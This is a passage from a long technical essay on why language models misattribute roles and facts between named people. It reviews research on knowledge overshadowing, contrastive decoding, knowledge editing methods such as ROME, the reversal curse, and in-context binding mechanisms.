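Anecdotal evidence from a large commercial model gives some support to the length prediction. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened. It correctly answered 0%. When they used a longer description of the thought experiment, which still said that the cat was dead, it answered 50%.

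Overshadowing can explain role confusion only when the prompt states the role. Martin Bernklau typed only his name and town into Copilot, so overshadowing could apply only if Copilot had retrieved a page that stated his role. Overshadowing also explains only why a model ignores "reported on". If the prompt also describes Lind's conviction, overshadowing doesn't explain why the model attributes it to Voss. The experiments didn't test this kind of error, because they did not include a second person whose attributes the model could wrongly assign to the first.

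Errors on ordinary questions suggest that strong associations are only part of the problem. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in 20 to 40% of wrong answers, the model named something that appears with the subject of the question more often than the right answer does. In 40 to 70%, the model's answer was more popular than the right one, whether or not it was more closely connected to the subject.

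### The deletion test

If overshadowing makes a model ignore a condition, deleting that condition from the prompt should barely change the next-word probabilities. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested for this by deleting one token at a time and comparing the probabilities with those for the full prompt. They also checked for plausible next words that appeared only when the token was present, a sign that the token still had some influence.

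The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that were correct with the share of errors the test caught. The scores reached 82% on random-token statements and ranged from 64% to 74% on a dataset called Celebrity.

These scores are less impressive than they look because Llama-2-7B made errors on 82.7% of the Celebrity prompts. If F1 counts errors as the cases to catch, flagging every prompt would score about 91%, compared with 73.8% for the deletion test. The deletion test was more useful for models that made fewer errors. Pythia-1B, for example, made errors on an average of 35.1% of the random-token statements. Flagging all of them would score about 52%, while the deletion test scored 59 to 71%.

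The 2025 version of the test predicted errors with 18 to 53% accuracy, depending on the task and model. Asking the models whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give predicted errors with only 0 to 5% accuracy.

Anyone who can see an open model's next-word probabilities can try the test on a role word. A suitable prompt is "At the fraud trial, the reporter Mara Voss was", because it remains grammatical without "the reporter". The probabilities below are invented:

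| Next word | With "the reporter" | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| convicted | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| present | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| covering | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

If every ratio were close to 1, the role word would have almost no effect. In this example it makes "covering" ten times as likely, but "convicted" still comes first. With a chatbot that doesn't display probabilities, a reader could ask each version of the question many times in new conversations and count the answers.

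The test can mislead. The probabilities may stay the same because another part of the prompt, such as a byline, also states the role, or because the model learned in training that Voss is a reporter. They may also stay the same if the question, such as where the trial took place, doesn't depend on the role. Unchanged probabilities are therefore a warning sign only when the role should affect the answer and nothing else indicates the role.

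Conversely, the probabilities may change just because the deletion makes the sentence ungrammatical. Removing "reported on" from "Mara Voss reported on the fraud trial" leaves "Mara Voss the fraud trial", which would change any model's probabilities. Replacing "reported on" with words that state another role, such as "was the defendant in", avoids this problem.

Even a large change does not prove that the model has linked the role to the right person, because the word "reporter" might make "covering" more likely for anyone the prompt mentions. A reader could check by adding "the defendant Otto Lind" to the prompt, swapping the two names, and seeing whether the answers swap too.

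### Contrastive decoding

The same comparison can also be used to change the answer. Contrastive decoding scores each plausible next word y by how much the condition increases its probability:

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

X is the full prompt and X′ is the prompt without the overshadowed condition. In the Voss example, "covering" has the highest score because its ratio is 10, while "convicted" has a negative one. Zhang and colleagues excluded very unlikely words by considering only those with at least 1% of the top word's probability. They separately handled words that were plausible only with the full prompt.

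They tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat, among other models. The table shows how often its answers exactly matched the right one:

| Task | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a well-known proverb with an unusual word, as instructed | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Answering from a passage in which the usual answer had been replaced | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Dating invented events | 41.4% | 65.0% |
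| Completing random-token statements | 20.8% | 46.8% |

The passage task is the most relevant to a search assistant, which has to follow the page it is given even when its training favours a different answer. Contrastive decoding more than tripled the score, but the model still got nearly three-quarters of the answers wrong. The method also slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's scores on two other tests, from 75.6% to 73.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its scores rose slightly on three others.

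Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt did not reliably reduce errors. In the 2024 experiments on Celebrity, it lowered Llama-2-13B's error rate from 86.1% to 80.8% but raised Mistral-7B's from 80.6% to 82.7%. An earlier form of contrastive decoding lowered the error rate to 76.4% for Llama-2-13B and 65.3% for Mistral-7B.

Contrastive decoding can only amplify an influence that already exists. If "the reporter" had no effect on the probabilities in the Voss example, every word would score zero and the method would have no basis for choosing "covering". Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found it harder to recover the right answer when overshadowing was stronger.

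### Does the error grow with model size?

The evidence that larger models do worse was uneven from the start. In the 2024 random-token experiments, average error rates for the Pythia family rose from 77.3% with 160 million weights to 82.1% with 2.8 billion, but hardly changed among the three sizes in between. At P = 100, the smallest model had a higher error rate (95.8%) than the largest (92.7%). Models from different families, such as Pythia and Llama, also differ in design and earlier training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

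In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues repeated the random-token experiment but measured the error after every pass through the training data. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The error rate typically climbed to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. The error appeared and disappeared sooner in larger models.

They explain that most of the prediction error at first comes from the frequent statements, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of those. Once the model predicts them well, the rare statements make up more of the remaining error, and training begins to correct the model's predictions of those too. Attention heads that focused on the distinctive token also appeared as the error rate fell.

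This contradicts the idea that larger models are always more prone to overshadowing. The two sets of results are compatible if the size law describes models that haven't finished learning the rare statements. A larger model could then look worse or better depending on when the researchers stopped training. The effect of popularity could also depend on when training stopped, because the error eventually disappeared even with 100 frequent statements for every rare one.

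But recovery in this experiment meant learning particular rare statements over many passes through a small dataset. A commercial model learns from far more varied text, and Huang, Yan and colleagues suggest that it may never learn all the rare statements well enough to recover. They did not test this on a commercial model.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary pretraining by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Training on the other text tended to undo what small models had just learned from a rare example, but this happened much less in larger models. The tasks involved ordering tokens and a form of addition, so this shows that size helps a model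 learn rare material, but not that it helps the model use a rare condition when a frequent one points to a different answer.

Larger models can also recall more obscure facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that Llama 3.1 405B recalled correctly had a median of 806. A larger model should likewise be more likely to know that a little-known court reporter is a reporter.

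Newer and more capable models can still miss a changed condition in a familiar setting. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each can meet a yellow one and all will become maroon.

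The models, which included OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on the original puzzles but often failed the easier versions, sometimes by reusing steps from the original solution. All of them did better when the researchers kept the logic of an easy version but changed the setting, for example from chameleons to football fans, so the failures are unlikely to come from a general inability to solve the easy puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in 11 models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Better prompting reduced the problem but did not remove it.

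*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a related weakness in 22 models answering multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy swung widely when the only change was how well known the wrong options were. This experiment and the puzzles show that a familiar association can still mislead recent models, but neither isolates the effect of model size.

A larger model is therefore more likely to have learned Voss's role, but it may still ignore "reported on" in a prompt about a fraud trial. Researchers could test whether size makes this more or less likely by training models of several sizes on the same news archive, running the deletion test on the same role words throughout training, and counting how often each model calls a reporter a convict.

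## What knowledge editing and the reversal curse show about stored facts

If a model's weights wrongly connect Mara Voss with fraud, the most direct repair would be to change those weights. Knowledge editing is meant to do this by changing a small part of a trained model so that it outputs a different fact. The edits usually produce the new answer, but they also have side effects, which are clues to how models store facts.

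### Writing a new value for a name

The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), comes from Meng and colleagues, whose causal tracing pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. Each of these layers applies two matrices in turn. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The vector k that enters W is a key identifying the subject, and the vector that comes out, Wk, is a value containing facts about that subject. An edit takes four steps:

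1. Choose a layer. In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to reworded prompts best at layer 18.
2. Find the subject's key, k*. The researchers placed the name after 50 short pieces of random text and averaged the vectors that entered W at the name's last token.
3. Find the new value, v*. A search looks for an output vector that makes the new answer probable but barely changes how the model continues "[subject] is a".
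4. Change W so that k* produces v*.

The last step uses this formula:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the researchers want and the one the layer produces now. C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that many keys share. ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. If you multiply the new W by k*, the fraction cancels and the result is exactly v*.

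Meng and colleagues used the method to make GPT-2 XL treat the physicist Pierre Curie as someone who worked in medicine. To illustrate the change to the layer with invented numbers, suppose Curie's key is (1, 0) and W turns it into (2, 0), where the first number favours "physics" and the second "medicine". The new value should be (0, 2), so the edit has to add (−2, 2). If we ignore C, the edit changes every other name's value by (−2, 2) times the overlap between that name's key and Curie's. If another scientist's name has the key (0, 1), the overlap is zero and the value stays the same. If the key is (0.3, 1), the edit adds (−0.6, 0.6), a small push from physics towards medicine.

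After the real edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often collaborated with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit. The edit had therefore changed more than one sentence about Curie without making the model describe every scientist as a doctor.

The researchers then tested 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built. ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, the true answer was more probable than the edited one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the figure fell to 40.4%.

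These results looked very good, but the method has a weakness. The key in the formula identifies the subject but not the relation. In "Pierre Curie was born in", the vector at "Curie" cannot depend on the words after it, so the edited layer produces the "medicine" value there too. The rest of the model then has to keep "medicine" from becoming the answer to a question about a birthplace.

### Facts that spread to other subjects

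In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found a problem that CounterFact had missed. They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the preceding text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

CounterFact missed this because its questions about other subjects didn't mention the edited one. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, for example, it would ask for the native language of Montesquieu. The researchers' new version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement first: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-J still found the true answer more probable than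 the edited one:

| Model | Question alone | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned in one layer, with a limit on the change | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several layers. The unedited model also did worse when the word "English" had just appeared, so the edits didn't cause all of the decline. But the unedited model's score fell by 20 points, while the ROME-edited model's fell by 46.

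This superficially resembles role confusion, since the model assigns an attribute of one named subject to another in the same text, but the comparison has limits. In the Louvre example, the edit also raised the model's highest logit, which suggests that it had written an unusually strong answer into the weights. Nobody has shown that ordinary training on a reporter's articles does the same.

### One answer to every question about a subject

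A second failure affects the edited subject itself. Mengqi Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it editing overfit in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. In their example, an edit changes the model's stored founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the model answers "Steve Jobs".

Their benchmark, EVOKE, asks questions to which the edited answer is never correct. Some keep the subject and change the relation, while others keep the relation and change the subject. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J gave the edited answer:

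| Question after the Microsoft edit | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject: "When was Microsoft founded?" | 0.63% | 37.5% | 33.45% | 54.15% |
| Same relation: "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | 0.31% | 56.46% | 0.95% | 2.51% |
| Two steps: "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | 0.27% | 42.51% | 25.80% | 41.03% |

Fine-tuning tied the new answer to both the subject and the relation, while ROME tied it almost entirely to the subject, as one would expect from a method whose key contains only the subject. After a ROME edit, the right answer to another question about the same subject was more probable than the edited answer in 6.77% of cases, down from 80.35%.

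This failure resembles role confusion more closely than the Louvre example does. The edited model produces the object in response to the name, and the rest of the question has little effect on its answer. Similarly, a model that responded mainly to the name "Mara Voss" would produce "fraud" after "Mara Voss reported on a trial for", where it is reasonable, and also after "Mara Voss was convicted of", where it is false.

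An editor, though, deliberately forces one answer onto a name, while a developer training on news articles doesn't set out to connect Voss with fraud. Editing overfit shows that a transformer's weights can hold a link from a name to an object that produces the object almost regardless of which relation the prompt asks about, but it doesn't show that pretraining commonly creates such links.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding reworded versions of the new fact made most of the overfitting results worse, perhaps because it taught the model to give the same answer however the sentence began. Adding other facts about the same subject helped. Their own method, Learn the Inference, helped more. It chooses the edit so that the model's internal vectors and output resemble those of an unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. With this method added, ROME's 54.15% fell to 10.18%, but the right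 answer still ranked above the edited one on only 28.38% of same-subject questions.

### "Is" and "is not"

A simpler test is to add the word "not", as in the negation ratio from the experiment with invented countries. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried this with nine editing methods. They made 2,000 edits per dataset and counted how often the model's answer exactly matched the edited one. They also turned the edits themselves into negative statements. These are the results for MEMIT with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of CounterFact:

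| Statement used for the edit | Prompt ends in "is" | Prompt ends in "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" | 81.5% | 97.8% |

Editing a model with the statement that Darrieux's language is *not* English usually made it answer "English" when asked for her language. A developer who edited a model to include "Mara Voss was not convicted of fraud" might create or strengthen the false claim that she was.

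Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact, where Llama gave the edited answer to only 4 to 8% of "is not" prompts after ordinary edits. Negative edits still went wrong on this dataset, producing the denied answer to 34 to 56% of "is" prompts. Some of the failures may also reflect a general weakness with negation, so it would help to know how often an unedited model names its original answer after "is not".

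The researchers found a similar result without using "not", when they showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the edited statement and asked whether it was true or false. After MEMIT edits on the CounterFact version, the model completed 93.4% of the prompts with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements true. If the edit had replaced the old fact throughout the model, the two figures should have been close.

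### Newer editing methods

Recent methods try to separate the fact that should change from everything else about the subject. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), from the same group as EVOKE, trained a small network to split a subject's vector into a part related to the fact being edited and a part unrelated to it. Their method, DiKE, changes the related part and keeps the other as stable as possible.

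Researchers tested whether editing one fact about a subject damaged the model's knowledge of other facts about it. For instance, they might change a country's head of state and then ask for the country's capital. LLaMA-3 scored 80.9% on these other facts before editing, 53.0% after ROME edits, 65.6% after AlphaEdit and 70.6% after DiKE. AlphaEdit protects a broad sample of unrelated knowledge but doesn't single out other facts about the same subject. DiKE does much better than ROME, but a single edit still lowers the score by about 10 points.

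*SUIT* (2025) takes a similar approach. It looks for the part of a key that is specific to one entity and leaves alone the parts that many entities share, such as being a proper noun. It also limits the change in the value to directions that determine which attribute the model retrieves. On LLaMA3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, it preserved unedited knowledge much better than AlphaEdit did, without reducing how often the edits worked.

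The improvements from splitting a subject's vector suggest that the relation is at least partly recoverable from the vector at the name. If that vector held only associated words, no part of it would belong to one relation, and splitting it should not help. However, DiKE's network also receives a vector for the relation, so it may be adding some of the separation itself.

### From A to B but not from B to A

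Edits also change a fact in only one direction, a limitation that turned out to be a property of models in general. Meng and colleagues found that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Changing both takes two edits.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that ordinary training has the same limitation. They made up 30 celebrities whose names always came before their descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another 30 whose descriptions came first. They wrote each fact in 30 ways, always in the same order, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion weights:

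| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, when the researchers gave the model a description whose name had always come first in training, the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the set. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on facts about other celebrities in both orders. In a further experiment with instructions, Llama models scored above 80% in the trained order and below 7% in the other.

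"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. The model could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning result, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders GPT-4's training data stated these facts. GPT-4 is also an old model, and widely repeated facts tend to appear in both orders, which can hide the problem.

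The limitation applies to recall from memory. If the prompt itself contains "A is B", GPT-4 can easily work out that B is A.

### Word order, inverse relations or binding?

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse follows from how training adjusts the weights. When a model trains on "A is B", it has to predict B after seeing A, so the update adds information about B to the model's vector for A. It never has to predict A from B in that sentence, so the update doesn't add information about A to the vector for B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer, showing that training on facts in one order leaves the weights needed for the other order at zero.

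Changing the training task improves answers to reversed questions, as expected if word order in training is the cause of the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model whose training includes filling in blanks using words on both sides. On a reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

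The models may instead fail because they haven't learned that "father of" and "son of" are inverse relations. To separate this explanation from word order, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. For the test families, the training text contained facts such as "A is the father of B" but never the matching "B is the son of A".

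| Question | Order of the names | Needs the inverse relation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the son of A?" | A, then B | Yes | Above 95% in the best settings |
| "Who is the father of B?" | B, then A | No | Far worse |

The models could use the inverse relation as long as the names stayed in the trained order. They failed when the order changed, even though the question used the relation they had trained on. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse to learn. For facts about people's jobs, the gap almost disappeared when the researchers included both orders in training. This is good evidence that missing knowledge of inverse relations is not the main cause, at least in small models trained on template sentences about a few relations.

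Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, show that word order isn't the whole explanation either. They trained standard transformers in which each person was a single unit with its own vector, rather than a name made of several tokens. The training data gave facts about some people in both orders and facts about others in only one. The models learned to reverse the facts given in only one order, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right person always ranks first. When they gave the same people two-token names, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

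Wang and Sun propose two reasons. One is inconsistency. A model builds its vector for a person it is reading about in its lower layers, but represents a person it is about to name in its upper layers. If it doesn't bind the two together as the same person, a fact learned about one is no use to the other. (Binding here means connecting different representations of one person, not connecting a person to an attribute in a prompt.)

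The other is entanglement. If names a and b activate a feed-forward layer with the vectors α and β, training on a also moves the model's vector for b, in proportion to the overlap αᵀβ. Almost the same arithmetic makes a ROME edit affect names with similar keys. In their experiments, performance fell as more people shared a first or last name. A design that predicts vectors for people instead of words made reversal possible, and memory layers that keep names apart improved it further. Both required the researchers to build in knowledge of where the model represents each person, so neither is a ready-made fix for a chatbot.

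I think the order and binding explanations complement each other, because training in one order creates a one-way link, and a model cannot reverse that link without a shared representation of each person.

Even models that pass reversal tests may not store a fact as a single entry that works in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained with fill-in-the-blank tasks. These models passed only when training had made them predict a fact's first entity as well as its second, and their internal vectors looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction.

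### What the direction of recall rules out

Co-occurrence has no direction, so if Daphne Barrington's name appears near a film title in 30 sentences, the title appears near her name in the same 30. A model that had stored only which words occur together should therefore get from the title to the name about as easily as the reverse. Berglund's models couldn't get from the title to the name at all, so they can't have stored only co-occurrences.

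That rules out the simplest version of the byline explanation, in which "Voss" and "fraud" are just near each other in the model's memory. It leaves two other possibilities:

| What the weights might hold | From "Voss" to "fraud" | From "fraud" to "Voss" | Does the relation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undirected pool of words | Yes | Yes | No |
| A one-way link from the name | Yes | Only if training also used that order | Hardly |
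| A fact with its relation | Only for "reported on a trial for" | Only if training also used that order | Yes |

The reversal curse doesn't help us choose between the last two rows, because it concerns the order of the words rather than who did what to whom. "Mara Voss reported on a fraud trial" and "Mara Voss committed fraud" both run from Voss to fraud. Editing overfit and the Narrative models' insensitivity to "not" show that one-way links that depend little on the relation can exist. But unedited LLaMA-3 scored 80.9% on varied questions about the same subjects, which it could hardly do if it ignored relations. Models probably hold both kinds of link, and a little-known reporter's role seems more likely than a country's capital to be stored as the kind that depends little on the relation.

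The one-way account also implies that the position of a byline matters, which no published experiment seems to have tested. A byline at the top of an article comes before the crime, so training should strengthen the link from the reporter to the crime, while a byline at the bottom should mainly strengthen the reverse link. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same invented articles, moving only the byline, and ask each copy "What was Mara Voss convicted of?" and "Who was convicted of fraud?"

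If the prediction is right, fixing the reversal curse could have a drawback, because training on every article in both directions might also teach a model to go from "fraud" to "Voss". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes a related point, that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid statement. For example, swapping the names in "Voss reported on Lind" makes the sentence false.

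### Could an edit clear Mara Voss?

A knowledge edit could probably stop an open model from completing "Mara Voss was convicted of" with "fraud", but it would still be a poor way to correct the claim.

The right new answer isn't obvious. CounterFact and EVOKE replace one object with another, such as French with English, but Voss has no real conviction to put in place of the false one. If an editor wrote in "nothing", overfitting might make the model generate claims that Voss has written nothing and works for nobody. Writing in "court reporter" as Voss's profession would be safer, since that answer does little harm if it appears in the wrong place, but it might leave the link to fraud intact. The results with "not" are a strong reason to avoid an edit that denies the conviction.

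A model may also make several false claims about the same person. Copilot gave Martin Bernklau several criminal pasts, each of which might need its own edit, and questions that start from the crime would need more edits. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) warns that several edits to one subject can disturb each other. In the DiKE paper's tests of up to eight simultaneous edits to the same subject, ROME's performance fell sharply, but DiKE's edits still nearly always worked.

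An edit also doesn't fix mistakes the model makes while reading. The sentence about Butner prison very probably came from a web page about James Keene, so changing what the model recalls about Keene might not have prevented the mistake. The edit could even cause new ones. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that a single edit can seriously damage a model's other answers whenever the edited subject appears in the prompt, and a search assistant's prompt is full of pages about the person being searched for.

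A company that runs a chatbot would usually do better to supply a correct biography in the prompt than to edit the model's weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods that retrieve the new fact remained reliable for both single edits and long series of edits. Supplying a biography only helps, however, if the model reads it correctly.

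### Checking for side effects

Anyone who did edit a model would need to test much more than the sentence they had changed. *UniEdit* (2025), a set of tests for edited models, includes other names for the subject and questions that combine several facts. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) adds distracting text before the question and examines up to 50 tokens of the answer, because an edited model sometimes gives the new answer and then returns to the old one. For an edit that changed Voss's supposed conviction, the checks might look like this:

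| What to check | Example | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Other wording | "Does Mara Voss have a criminal record?" | The model says yes |
| Longer answers | "Write a short biography of Mara Voss." | The conviction returns in a later sentence |
| Another form of the name | "What was the reporter M. Voss convicted of?" | The model names a crime |
| Other facts about Voss | "Which newspaper does Mara Voss write for?" | The edited answer appears, or a correct answer has gone |
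| Other people | "Mara Voss covered the trial. Otto Lind was convicted of" | The model no longer says "fraud" |
| The reverse direction | "Who was convicted in the Lind fraud trial?" | The model names Voss |

Researchers should ask the model each question before and after the edit, because it may already have been getting some wrong. With an open model, they can also compare the probabilities of every possible next word. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues do this by adding up P(w) × log(P(w) / P*(w)) over every word w, where P is the probability before the edit and P* the probability after it. A result near zero means the edit barely changed the model's predictions for that prompt.

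One of the standard checks would need changing for Voss. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing* counts an edit as a success only if the old answer appears nowhere in the text. By that rule, "Mara Voss reported on a fraud trial" would fail because it contains the word "fraud". The checker has to work out who committed the fraud.

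## How models link names to attributes within a prompt

To read a prompt correctly, a model has to connect each name with the right facts. Researchers call this binding. The model has to form these connections in its activations while processing the prompt, because the prompt may state facts that appeared nowhere in the training text.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with very short prompts. In one, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok".

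They proposed that the model tags each pair with a binding ID, much as a cloakroom puts one ticket on a coat and gives the matching ticket to its owner. Alice and France get one tag, Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. In their account, the model simply adds the tag to the vector that is already there:

vector at a name = f(name) + b(k)

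vector at a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair. The tags b(k) and c(k) can differ as long as the model can match them.

If this is right, swapping the tags should make the model swap its answers. The researchers tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights:

1. They ran the model on 500 prompts with different names and countries, and averaged the vectors at the first country and at the second. Subtracting one average from the other cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two tags.
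2. They ran the model on a new prompt, such as the one about Alice and Bob, and saved its activations.
3. They added the difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". France now had Bob's tag and Thailand had Alice's.
4. They asked where each person lived.

The text still put Alice in France, but the model now placed her in Bangkok. The table shows how often its answers agreed with the text:

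| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Countries, using random vectors of the same size | 98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers because the names and countries matched again. (The scores correct for the model's general preference for whichever country comes later in the prompt.)

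The tag holds more than the word's location in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information as if the two names had swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The tags also worked across subjects. In prompts with three pairs, tags taken from sentences about people's favourite foods gave 80% accuracy on the question about cities, compared with 88% for tags from the city prompts and about 33% for guessing. A tag therefore seems to record which pair a word belongs to, and little about how the sentence relates the two words in that pair.

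Models don't always use a shared tag to bind. In a multiple-choice task, a different model combined each option and its letter directly in one vector. The tag swaps worked better in larger models than smaller ones.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Most of those prompts had only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 entries and found that models combine three ways of finding an answer.

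In positional retrieval, the model identifies the relevant entry's place in the list, such as fourth, and fetches the answer from there. In lexical retrieval, it uses a word in the question to find the entry, so a question about Tim leads to the entry that contains "Tim". In reflexive retrieval, it follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

The pointer is necessary because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim, which is enough to answer "What does Tim love?" But the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to attend to "tea", retrieve the pointer to Tim stored there, and use it to find "Tim".

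In an ordinary prompt, all three methods lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers used activation patching with two prompts:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Entry 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Entry 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Entry 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
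| Right answer | tea | pie |

They ran the second prompt and stopped at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. By then, the vector at the final token contains the information about what to fetch. They copied this vector into the run on the first prompt, so the model used directions from the second prompt to search the first list. Each method then gives a different answer:

| Retrieval method | Directions in the copied vector | Answer from the first list |
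|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second entry | jam |
| Lexical | The entry with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

If the patch had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

"Pie" was also the right answer to the second prompt, so the copied vector might have contained the finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which wasn't in the first list. If the vector had contained the finished answer, the model would have said "cod". It didn't say "cod" until they patched one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer.

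Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. They wrote ten tasks, such as finding which box held an object. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two.

Positional retrieval largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of a 20-entry list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. For middle entries, lexical retrieval became more important when the answer was the last item in its entry, and reflexive retrieval became more important when the answer was the first.

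The patch was designed to make the methods disagree, so this doesn't mean that the models got 80% of the middle entries wrong. In one set of unpatched tests, the smallest Gemma model answered 98% of questions correctly.

The researchers then combined the three methods in one formula, which gives each entry i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the entries that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. An expression in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, so lexical and reflexive retrieval each support a single entry. N is a bell curve centred on entry p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. The weights w set how much each method counts.

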